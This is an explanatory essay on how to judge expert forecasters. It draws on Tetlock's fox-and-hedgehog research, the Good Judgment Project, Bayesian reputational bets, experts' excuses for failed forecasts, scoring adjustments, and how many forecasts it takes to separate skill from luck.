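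Averaging improves hedgehogs' forecasts more than foxes'. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes, and that the two averages were about equally accurate. If an event has a 50% chance and two rival hedgehogs say 90% and 10%, each has an expected score of 0.41, and averaging their forecasts improves this to 0.25. Two foxes who say 55% and 45% gain much less from averaging.

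Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, suggest that clients consult hedgehogs to learn the range of possible outcomes. Tschoegl had worked as an economic forecaster in Tokyo, where fund managers seemed to follow a rough rule of talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then looking at the average and spread of their views. A hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus is no use for this purpose. The client also needs to know which way each hedgehog leans, and a government that hires only one hedgehog gets none of the benefit.

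### How imagining scenarios misled the foxes

Foxes have a weakness too, which Tetlock found by asking experts to think through detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he first asked them whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into many branches, combining different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each. Collins reports that the experts' probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

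This happens because each branch seems plausible when a person imagines it in detail. Suppose a fox starts with a 30% chance that Quebec will leave and a 70% chance that it will stay. Tetlock then describes four ways it might leave and four ways it might stay. The fox gives each way of leaving a 15% chance, making 60%, and each way of staying a 25% chance, making 100%. Scaling the 160% total down to 100% puts the chance of leaving at 37.5%, up from 30%, though the fox has learned nothing new about Quebec.

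The foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level even after this kind of correction. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories and went back to their original forecasts, so the exercise did little harm to their accuracy. LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited. Still, anyone consulting an open-minded expert would do well to ask for an overall probability before discussing scenarios, and to be suspicious if it rises afterwards.

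### Whether the scale worked a second time

Tetlock and his colleagues tested thinking style on new people in the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Tetlock and their co-authors report the results in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, which covers 743 volunteers who each made at least 30 forecasts over two years. The volunteers took psychological tests before each season. For the fox and hedgehog measure, they answered a single question about which animal they resembled when making predictions.

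In the table, a positive correlation means that people with more of the trait tended to be more accurate. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with more of the trait is the better forecaster. The formula, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, assumes that both the trait and accuracy roughly follow bell curves.

| Trait or habit | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
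|---|---|---|
| Low need to reach conclusions quickly | 0.03 | 51% |
| More fox than hedgehog | 0.09 | 53% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers | 0.15 | 55% |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 | 56% |
| Raven's matrices (pattern puzzles) | 0.23 | 57% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Frequency of updating | 0.49 | 66% |

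People who called themselves foxes again did slightly better, but the difference was too small to help much in picking the better forecaster. The paper treats the relationship as not significant, although a correlation of 0.09 would be significant at the usual 5% level if nearly all 743 people answered the question. Actively open-minded thinking, which means judging evidence fairly even when it goes against one's own view, was no more useful for picking forecasters.

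This is a weak test of Tetlock's original finding. Asking people one question about themselves is a crude substitute for a full questionnaire, though even if half the variation in their answers were noise, the underlying correlation would be only about 0.13. The researchers also describe a scale from 1 to 5 but report scores as high as 6, so it is unclear what they analysed. The volunteers were not all political experts, and their questions stayed open for 109 days on average, while Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst on forecasts years ahead. The original finding may well hold for professional pundits making long-range forecasts, but it has not held up as a strong general rule for spotting good forecasters.

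Intelligence predicted accuracy better than thinking style did, at least at first. The correlation between accuracy and scores on the pattern puzzles was 0.22 for the first 50 questions but only 0.10 for the last 50, perhaps because practice narrowed the gap between high and low scorers. The volunteers were also unusually bright, with a higher average score on the puzzles than a sample of University of Toronto students. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points out that intelligence would probably matter more in the general population, where it varies more. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes short tests that adjust to each person's performance, and these predicted accuracy in two separate groups of forecasters.

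Frequent updating had the strongest relationship with accuracy. People who revise their forecasts can use later news, which makes their later forecasts better. When Mellers and her colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared. The habit is therefore useful in an adviser who will follow a situation for months, but it doesn't identify the person to ask for a single forecast today. Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement, which he calls "perpetual beta", predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and for a definition of the trait, and found neither.

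### What an expert's arguments reveal

Someone choosing an expert can read the expert's writing, but usually can't give them a personality test. Gardner and Tetlock say that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover", adding support for one conclusion, while foxes said "however" more often. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used software to detect uncertain statements and found significantly more of them among the 500 best forecasters in its data than among the 500 worst.

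Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, ran a much larger test on 55,463 explanations that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had written for their forecasts. They had the language model GPT-4o rate each explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as use of statistics, extreme confidence and oversimplification. They then fitted a formula that weighted the patterns to predict accuracy. Among people with at least ten explained forecasts in a season, the formula's score had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy. When they applied the formula unchanged to a later study with different people and questions, the correlation was still 0.46.

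Extreme confidence, oversimplification and ignoring evidence against one's view were associated with worse forecasts. Tetlock said much the same about hedgehogs, so his distinction may work better when someone else rates experts' arguments than when experts describe themselves. The score doesn't only measure thinking style, though, because forecasters also scored higher for agreeing with teammates, and working in a team improves accuracy by itself.

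Human readers noticed some of the same signs but weighed them badly. They gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy, and they barely lowered their ratings for extreme confidence. The model's ratings were better at detecting weak forecasters than at separating good ones from the best. A buyer could reasonably use an expert's writing to rule out the worst candidates, but it is less reliable for choosing the best one.

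### Cochrane's defence of hedgehogs

In his Cato Unbound essay *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, John Cochrane argues that Tetlock tested hedgehogs on the wrong kind of forecast. Tetlock mostly asked what will happen, such as whether inflation will rise, whereas economists mostly study what a policy would change, such as how much a trillion-dollar stimulus would add to GDP. Cochrane thinks the best way to answer such policy questions is to stick to a few principles, like supply and demand, and that people who mix many perspectives "end up hopelessly muddled". His main example is Milton Friedman, who argued from simple logic in 1968 that continued inflation would not lower unemployment and would lead to stagflation.

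Gardner and Tetlock reply that finding a famous success is easier than keeping score, and that hedgehogs have so far done badly whenever someone has kept score. They agree that Cochrane's idea deserves a test but doubt it for two reasons. Nobody has shown that experts predict changes of policy or regime any better than they predict outcomes. And experts are less accurate when they judge more complicated combinations of events, sometimes rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts.

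Neither reason fully answers Cochrane, because an economist can know what a tariff would do without knowing whether parliament will pass it. The chance that a tariff passes and prices rise is different from the chance that prices rise if it passes.

Robin Hanson suggests collecting forecasts of the form "if this policy passes, growth will be 3%" and scoring the ones whose condition comes true. This takes many more forecasts, since the assessor has to discard the rest. It also leaves room for dispute, because governments rarely enact a policy exactly as the forecaster imagined it. The Good Judgment Project asked some conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee didn't. People who did well on other kinds of question tended to do well on these too, which is some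 evidence that conditional forecasting doesn't need a different type of mind.

But these questions can't fully test Cochrane's claim. If growth is 3% after a stimulus, we can score a forecast of 3%, but not a hedgehog's claim that the stimulus would add one percentage point, because we don't know what growth would have been without it. An assessor could test such claims better with policies assigned by lottery, by comparing the places that received the policy with those that didn't. Until someone runs such a test, Tetlock's results are a good reason to distrust hedgehogs' predictions of events, but a much weaker reason to distrust their views on cause and effect.

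### Hanson on what buyers want

Hanson doubts that most buyers would use a better guide to accuracy if they had one. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, also on Cato Unbound, he describes trying to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate than their existing methods, but still weren't interested. A reporter also told him that a large media company had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records because readers didn't care.

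Hanson thinks people neglect accuracy because forecasts serve other purposes. Readers enjoy clever pundits and like to be associated with impressive people. Universities reward academics more for mastering difficult methods than for being right. A manager who needs support for a project doesn't want a record showing that respected colleagues expected it to fail. Hedgehogs suit many of these purposes because they are easy to understand and classify. Hanson therefore thinks better methods will change little unless people who ignore accuracy start to lose respect. He would like to legalise betting on disagreements and make it shameful to refuse a fair bet.

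Gardner and Tetlock largely agree, and add that experts have good reasons to avoid being scored. A famous columnist who does badly in a contest is embarrassed. One who does fairly well may still only match the column's readers and lose to a simple extrapolation rule, which would disappoint people who expected deep insight. Inside a company, a contest might show that senior people forecast no better than their assistants. Gardner and Tetlock hope that well-known public tournaments will make it harder for experts to refuse scoring, and imagine a consumer guide that compares pundits' accuracy.

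Hanson's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some of it has a simpler explanation. Summarising Tetlock's last chapter, LeCompte writes that the public lacks the resources to check forecasts, or doesn't think it worth the trouble, and so relies on fame and institutional affiliation. If the difficulty of checking is the main obstacle, reliable scores that are easy to look up should change whom people listen to, but if Hanson is right, they mostly won't. The companies that turned down his markets already believed the markets were accurate, which supports his view. Under either explanation, being in demand as an expert is poor evidence of accuracy.

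### How far traits can replace a record

Past accuracy is a better guide than any of these traits. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the score based on their written explanations. Using the table's formula, a buyer choosing between two people would pick the better one about 75% of the time from their records and 69% of the time from their explanations. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because this measure of accuracy partly rewarded diligence by giving credit for answering more questions.

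Mellers and her colleagues combined tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness into a score that had a correlation of 0.31 with forecasting accuracy. At that level, someone who chose the higher scorer of two candidates would pick the more accurate forecaster about 60% of the time. Adding training, teamwork, time spent and updating raised the correlation to 0.64 and the success rate to 72%, but some of that information is available only once a person has started forecasting. The figures would probably be lower for new candidates, because the researchers fitted these combinations to the same people they were describing.

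An employer with fifty applicants and no accuracy scores could improve the shortlist by using tests and writing samples, and would lose little by ignoring fame and the finer differences in credentials. The employer should then start scoring the people on the shortlist, partly because traits such as a habit of saying "however" are easier to fake than results.

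## What to do when experts explain away a failed forecast

An employer who starts scoring experts will soon hear reasons why the bad scores shouldn't count. Tetlock, who heard many, asked experts to state before the event how much the outcome should change their minds. He later recalculated their scores as if their excuses were true.

### Reputational bets

Tetlock called these commitments *reputational bets*. Before the event, experts said how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely each outcome was if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Afterwards they stated their confidence again.

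Suppose a Soviet specialist in 1988 is 70% confident that the Communist Party has a firm grip on power, which leaves 30% for the rival view that its grip is weak. The specialist gives the party a 20% chance of losing power within five years if its grip is firm, and a 60% chance if its grip is weak. The party then loses power. Before the event, the chance that the specialist was right and the party would fall was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that the rival was right and the party would fall was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Only those two possibilities are left, so the specialist's confidence should now be

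0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18) = 0.44.

This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The specialist supplied all the numbers in it, and so can't object that the answer depends on someone else's opinion of the Soviet Union.

LeCompte reports that after a failed forecast, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes's rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. After a successful forecast, foxes changed theirs by 60% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 80%. The table applies these averages to the specialist, who starts at 0.70. The forecast succeeds if the party keeps power, which had a probability of 0.8 on the specialist's view and 0.4 on the rival's. The last column adds a second bet on the same terms.

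| | After a failure | After a success | After a failure, then a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Average fox | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Average hedgehog | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Foxes changed their minds too slowly, but about equally slowly in both directions. Hedgehogs took most of the credit for a success and little of the blame for a failure. In the last column, the hedgehog ends up more confident than at the start, although the two results together should have made them less confident. Someone who keeps updating this way can become almost certain of a theory with a mediocre record. Collins notes that some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction in some of the exercises, which is worse than the average suggests.

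The bets also exposed a mistake in the original forecasts. Someone who is only 70% confident in their own view should give the party's fall an overall probability of 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins writes that few experts allowed for other views without prompting. They nearly always forecast as if their own view were certainly right, which here means a probability of 0.2. When the party falls, that forecast gets a worse quadratic score (0.64) than the one that allows for the rival view (0.46). An assessor can avoid the problem by asking the expert for the separate numbers and calculating the overall probability.

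### Seven ways to explain a failure

Tetlock listed seven *belief-system defences*, arguments that let experts keep their theory after a forecast has failed. Hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did after serious mistakes. While Tetlock was finishing his book, supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used several of them. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* describes how some said that inspectors would still find the weapons if everyone was patient, and others said that Saddam's party had smuggled them into Syria. The table gives one example of each defence. Some are excuses people made, and the rest are events that a forecaster could easily use as an excuse.

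| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The test wasn't fair | Inspectors found no weapons in Iraq because they were looking in the wrong country. |
| An outside shock intervened | The attacks of 11 September 2001 upset forecasts about American foreign policy from that summer. |
| I was almost right | Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point. |
| I was right but early | The 1999 book *Dow 36,000* expected American share prices to reach that level within a few years. They got there in 2021. |
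| Nobody could have known | The Soviet collapse was a unique event with no record of similar cases to learn from. |
| It was the right mistake | Overestimating Saddam's arsenal was safer than underestimating it. |
| It was bad luck | The website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance in 2016, and he won. |

Any of these could be true in a particular case, and FiveThirtyEight's defence is a good one. The list is suspicious because experts seldom apply it to their successes. They rarely say that a correct forecast was a close call, or that an outside shock saved it.

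### Misremembered forecasts

Some experts saw no need to explain a failed forecast because they didn't remember being wrong. According to Menand, they routinely claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than the record showed, and some became defensive when Tetlock's researchers pointed this out. Psychologists call this misremembering *hindsight bias*. LeCompte adds that experts also remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than they had been, and that hedgehogs' memories were more distorted than foxes'.

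Fairly modest errors of memory could have the same effect as an excuse. Suppose the Soviet specialist remembers giving the party's fall a 40% chance, when the recorded figure is 20%, and remembers the rival view as implying 50%, when the agreed figure was 60%. Bayes's rule applied to these false memories gives a confidence of 0.65, the same as the average hedgehog's final figure. The sizes of the errors are invented, but with errors like these someone could ignore most of a failure while believing that they had updated properly.

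The obvious remedy is to write forecasts down and show them to the expert before asking what the expert has learned. If nobody wrote them down, asking the expert to explain how the opposite outcome could have happened should help a little. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), cite experiments in which this reduced hindsight bias. In Tetlock's study, going back over the conditions at the time moved experts' recollections part of the way towards their real forecasts. Imagining alternative histories was less useful, because it again led experts to give probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

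### Double standards for evidence

Experts were also harder on evidence that threatened their views than on evidence that supported them. Suppose a historian finds a document in a Moscow archive suggesting that Soviet leaders were more afraid of the West than hawks had assumed. A dove might accept it at once, while a hawk would ask whether it is genuine, whether it is typical, and why somebody released it now. If the document had suggested the opposite, they would swap roles. LeCompte reports that Tetlock found this pattern in all kinds of experts, though more strongly in hedgehogs. Foxes reluctantly admitted to it when challenged, but hedgehogs defended it, arguing that claims against established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny.

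Hedgehogs have a reason to hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. If a claim already has a lot of evidence behind it, a document that contradicts it is more likely to be a forgery or a fluke than one that agrees with it. But evidence can meet that standard, so a sceptic who asks whether the document is genuine should revise their view more once three independent laboratories say that it is. Hedgehogs responded less than foxes to the quality of unwelcome evidence, which suggests that checking the evidence wasn't their only motive.

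### How Tetlock built the excuses into the scores

The excuses could still be true. Hedgehogs might have been unlucky, faced harder questions, or been right in ways that a simple score doesn't measure. Tetlock therefore adjusted the scores to give hedgehogs credit for each possibility and checked whether they caught up with the foxes. LeCompte's summary gives these results.

| Adjustment | Effect on the gap between foxes and hedgehogs |
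|---|---|
| Difficulty of the questions | Both groups improved, and hedgehogs did not catch up |
| Different costs for false alarms and misses | No reasonable weighting closed the gap |
| Extra credit for bold forecasts that came true | No reasonable bonus closed the gap |
| Disputed outcomes | No help to hedgehogs |
| Near misses | The gap narrowed, but only implausibly large credit closed it |

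The simplest way to allow for the difficulty of an expert's questions is to subtract the score that a base-rate forecast would have earned on them. Suppose a hedgehog scores 0.24 in a volatile region where the base rate scores 0.25, and a fox scores 0.10 in a stable region where the base rate scores 0.09. Lower is better, so the fox's raw score looks far better, but the hedgehog beat the base rate by 0.01 and the fox lost to it by 0.01. An adjustment like this can reverse a ranking, yet Tetlock's hedgehogs still scored worse than his foxes after it, which is good evidence that they hadn't simply been given harder questions.

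**False alarms and misses.** The ordinary quadratic score penalises a false alarm and a miss equally if the forecasts are equally far off. An expert who issues many warnings may reply that missing a war is much worse than predicting one that never comes. An assessor can test this defence by multiplying the penalty on events that happened by some weight. Suppose ten countries are at risk of a coup and two have one. A hedgehog gave every country a probability of 0.6 and a fox gave every country 0.3.

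| Weight on events that happened | Hedgehog's total penalty | Fox's total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 4.64 |

The hedgehog scores as well as the fox when the assessor treats a miss as about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be reasonable for coups. But forgiving false alarms about disasters helps only the extreme pessimists among Tetlock's hedgehogs, who expected too much change for the worse. His hedgehogs also included extreme optimists, who expected too much change for the better.

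A weighted score is safer for reanalysing old forecasts than for collecting new ones, because it is no longer proper, meaning that forecasters can improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. With a weight of 3 on misses, someone who believes that a coup has a 20% chance gets the best expected score by saying 43%. Tetlock and Mellers prefer to let analysts report plain probabilities and let politicians decide how much each kind of error matters. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, a government should act on any probability above 25%, and the analyst doesn't need to exaggerate. For rare catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which penalises missed disasters heavily but still rewards honest reporting.

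**Bold forecasts.** Hedgehogs gave more forecasts of 0 or 1 than foxes did, and some of these were spectacularly right. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) credits hedgehogs with rare successes, such as foreseeing civil war in Yugoslavia and the invasion of Kuwait, but also lists many false alarms, including a global depression. A bonus for correct bold forecasts would reward the successes, but also bluffing. If each correct forecast of 1 earned a bonus of 0.1, anyone who thought an event more than 73% likely would score best by calling it certain.

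Experts sometimes claimed that the researchers had recorded the wrong outcome. Researchers can adjust for this by scoring the forecast again using the expert's version of events. This can change the score of a single forecast a lot. For example, the squared error of a 0.3 forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.49 if the outcome changes from "no" to "yes". But foxes and hedgehogs disputed outcomes about equally often, so accepting their complaints didn't favour either group.

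Tetlock and colleagues later did the same with the side exercises on borders and nuclear weapons, comparing specialists with non-specialists. They tried counting India as a declared nuclear power in the first five years after 1988, because it had tested a device but made no declaration. The average five-year scores stayed at 0.02 for specialists and 0.03 for non-specialists. When they changed the outcome for the China-India border, the 25-year border scores worsened from 0.15 to 0.17, by roughly the same amount for both groups.

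Giving credit for **near misses** was the only adjustment that clearly helped the hedgehogs, because they had more misses to claim credit for. Suppose a hedgehog gave Quebec's departure from Canada a probability of 0.8 and a fox gave it 0.3. Quebec stayed, so the hedgehog scores 0.64 and the fox 0.09. The hedgehog says that Quebec nearly left. If the assessor counts the outcome as 0.2 instead of 0 when scoring the hedgehog, the score improves to (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. The assessor would have to count it as 0.5 for the hedgehog to match the fox. Tetlock found that closing the overall gap between hedgehogs and foxes also required an implausible amount of credit.

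"Reasonable" and "implausible" are Tetlock's own judgements, and a hedgehog might draw the line elsewhere. Still, the foxes kept their lead under several quite different adjustments, so one unfair scoring decision is unlikely to have produced it. Hedgehogs also argued that they were trying to attract reporters and influence events, not to be accurate. But experts with this motive were no more likely to be hedgehogs, and no less accurate, than experts without it.

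### How much one near miss can change

Credit for near misses is fairer if it applies to everyone's forecasts, including those that nearly failed. When Tetlock and colleagues did this for the nuclear exercise, they first sought advice from other colleagues on which alternative histories were plausible. They considered whether Pakistan, India and North Korea might not have become declared nuclear powers, and whether nine other countries might have. Only a nuclear-armed Iran seemed at least moderately plausible.

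They then scored all the forecasts again as if Iran had acquired the bomb in 2008. The specialists' lead over non-specialists grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired nuclear weapons, everybody's scores got much worse and the lead shrank to 0.36. Assuming that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded made the scores for border forecasts slightly worse, but the difference between specialists and non-specialists remained insignificant.

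In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, and non-specialists gave it 13%. There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the specialists had the better quadratic score on the ten- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. Nobody knows how close that came to happening. This is a good reason not to rank experts on one question, however important, though it doesn't excuse any particular bad forecast.

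### When to accept an excuse

Outside shocks are usually a poor excuse, because a probability forecast already covers them. If an expert gives a government a 95% chance of surviving the year, the other 5% has to include every way it could fall, from a lost vote to an assassination. An expert who can't judge the risk of war can instead forecast what will happen if there is no war. If war breaks out, the assessor then doesn't score the forecast, whether it looks good or bad.

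An expert who claims to have been "right but early" deserves credit only if they committed to dates. Someone who gives a regime a 30% chance of collapsing within five years and a 70% chance within twenty has made two forecasts, and can do badly on one and well on the other. But an expert who predicts collapse within five years and, when it doesn't happen, asks for fifteen more has replaced a failed forecast with a new one. The new forecast may be right, but that doesn't help anyone who acted on the old one.

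The "right mistake" defence can justify a decision, but not a probability estimate. Tetlock and Mellers mention the journalist Ron Suskind's report that Vice President Dick Cheney thought even a 1% chance of overlooking Iraqi weapons was intolerable. They also mention that George Tenet, the CIA director, assured the Bush administration that the case for the weapons was a "slamdunk". The absence of weapons counts against Tenet's claim, which was about the facts, but doesn't refute Cheney's position, which was about how much risk to accept.

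An expert who says "nobody could have known" may have given the outcomes similar probabilities, but the excuse is inconsistent with having given one of them 95%. Collins observes that experts whose forecasts failed often ended up sounding like the sceptics who think political forecasting is hopeless. An assessor can accept their explanation and ask whether they now want to lower their confidence in their other forecasts.

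A single failed forecast may be bad luck, so assessors should not treat every one as a blunder. But luck is a weaker explanation for a series of failures. If an expert correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance, four or more of them will happen only about 1% of the time.

When an expert says a failed forecast was almost right, it helps to ask which of their successful forecasts were almost wrong. An expert who can list five near misses but no narrow successes is probably making excuses. LeCompte reports that experts tended not to let their rivals use the near-miss defence. Hedgehogs were also more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable but recent years, when their own forecasts were at stake, as full of accidents.

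### Agreeing in advance what will count

An excuse is much easier to judge before anyone knows who will need it. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with a dispute about China. One side thinks that China is expansionist and that the United States should arm China's neighbours, while the other thinks that China is mainly defensive and that arming them could provoke it. Each side can explain almost anything afterwards by calling an aggressive act defensive or a peaceful one a tactical pause.

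Tetlock and Mellers propose that both sides say beforehand what should change their minds. If the Chinese navy became more aggressive over islands and oil rights than one side expected, that side might agree to lower its confidence from 0.9 to 0.75. Its odds of being right would then fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which implies that it considers such aggression three times as likely if its rivals are right as if it is right itself. The rivals would accept a similar loss of confidence if China settled its disputes through negotiation and arbitration.

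Experts can also allow for a faulty test in advance. Suppose the Soviet specialist thinks there is a 20% chance that the bet will be worthless as a test, in which case the probability of the party's fall would be 0.4 whichever view was right. The probability of the fall is then 0.24 on the specialist's view and 0.56 on the rival's. If the party falls, Bayes's rule lowers the specialist's confidence to 0.50, instead of to the original 0.44.

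To justify staying at 0.65, as the average hedgehog did, the specialist would have had to say beforehand that the bet had a 77% chance of being worthless as a test. With that much doubt, a success should have raised the specialist's confidence only to 0.73, not to the hedgehog's 0.80. An allowance made in advance reduces the credit for success as well as the blame for failure, which removes most of the temptation to exaggerate it.

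Nobody can anticipate every excuse, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers grade the ones that come up later. The reviewers would use a "Lakatosian scorecard", named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, to rate how forcefully someone dismisses an awkward result and whether their explanation leads to new predictions that could fail. For example, specialists on borders and secession forecast no better than non-specialists. One possible excuse is that the study rushed the specialists, but it rushed the non-specialists too, so this doesn't explain why the specialists had no lead. Another is that researchers understand the causes of secession less well than the engineering of nuclear weapons. That excuse is better because it can be tested. If it is right, specialists should have a larger lead in fields with sounder science.

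For an ordinary assessment, a single page completed before the event would cover most disputes. It should record:

- the forecast, the deadline, and the source that will settle the outcome;
- any conditions under which the assessor will drop the question;
- the expert's confidence in their own view, and the probability of the outcome on that view and on a rival's;
- whether near misses earn credit, how much, and who decides, with the same rule for every forecaster.

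The expert can still back out of the bet afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers expect embarrassment to discourage this, but Tetlock had promised his own experts anonymity, so they could ignore their bets without being shamed in public. An employer gives the expert more reason to honour the bet by keeping the written record and bringing it out the next time the expert asks to be believed.

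## How many forecasts it takes to tell skill from luck

Luck can make a mediocre expert look good, so an employer who keeps scores needs to know how many forecasts it takes to tell skill from luck. Two experts of similar skill may have to answer hundreds of questions before the better one is clearly ahead, but a large difference in skill shows up much sooner.

### The sample-size calculation

Suppose every question has a 0.7 chance of resolving "yes". One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. If the answer is yes, they score 0.09 and 0.16, so the first gains 0.07 on the second. If it is no, they score 0.49 and 0.36, so the first loses 0.13. The better forecaster's expected lead per question is

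0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The lead on a single question varies far more than that, with a standard deviation of (0.07 + 0.13) × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the average lead has a standard deviation of 0.092/√n, called its *standard error*. The last column of the table gives the chance that the average lead will be more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual test for ruling out luck.

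| Independent questions | Standard error | Expected lead, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 340 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 660 | 0.004 | 2.8 | 80% |

After 20 questions, the worse forecaster will be ahead 23% of the time. After 100, it will still happen 12% of the time.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are. If one always states the true chance q and the other is always off by d, it takes about 31 × q(1 − q)/d² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When q is 0.7, that is about 2,600 questions for a gap of 0.05 and about 73 for a gap of 0.3.

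Tetlock's experts answered a little under a hundred questions each, too few to rank two similar experts reliably. His comparison of foxes with hedgehogs is more reliable because averaging across each group greatly reduces the effect of individual luck.

### Why real records are less informative

The calculation assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, but real questions are often related. The supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) lists the questions from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. At least sixteen are about Syria, including three about the number of registered refugees and two about whether or when rebels would take Aleppo. Someone who expected the war to get worse could have done well on many of these questions because of one correct belief or one lucky guess.

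If questions come in groups of m, and the leads within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the assessor needs about 1,850 questions to match the 660 independent ones.

A shock that affects every group is worse. A financial crisis, for example, could change the answers to questions about Greek debt, Italian elections and oil prices at once. If every pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.02, the standard error would never fall below 0.013, however many questions the assessor asked, which is more than the 0.01 lead the assessor is trying to detect. Asking questions over several years helps, because one shock then affects a smaller share of them.

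Better forecasters can easily do worse than weaker ones on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that trained teams scored 1.44 on the doubled scale, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

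Comparisons are even harder when people choose their own questions. This favours anyone who picks easy ones and gives any two people fewer questions in common. In the tournament's third year, the average participant answered 55 of the 233 questions. Two people who each picked 55 at random would have about 13 in common.

### Why the best of many looks too good

Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people each answer enough questions to bring the standard error of each person's average score down to 0.01. The best of them will typically finish about 0.032 ahead of the group average, and the top 2% will average 0.024 ahead. These leads are due entirely to luck, so we should expect no lead from the same people the next year. This is called *regression to the mean*, and it happens to some extent whenever an assessor picks people by scores that partly reflect luck.

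An employer who hires the top scorer from a large field should therefore expect that person to do somewhat worse afterwards. The best way to find out how much of the lead was skill is to score the same people on new questions.

### The Good Judgment Project's test

The Good Judgment Project ran this test on a large scale. It was one of five competing research groups given the same questions by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA tried to avoid questions with obvious answers, meaning events with a probability below 10% or above 90%. The Project won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years. In the first three years, 2,860 of the Project's volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions whose answers became known.

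Nearly all the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and they received a small payment whatever their scores. The Project randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year, it took the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental groups, about the top 2%, and put these 60 superforecasters into five elite teams. Because the Project chose from every group, people couldn't qualify just by having been in a well-trained team.

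Before seeing the results, the Project informally asked experts what would happen. Tetlock and colleagues report that some expected the lucky "supers" to fall back towards the average, while others expected the supers to keep doing well because of their past performance and intelligence. The table shows average second-year scores, on the doubled scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

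| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

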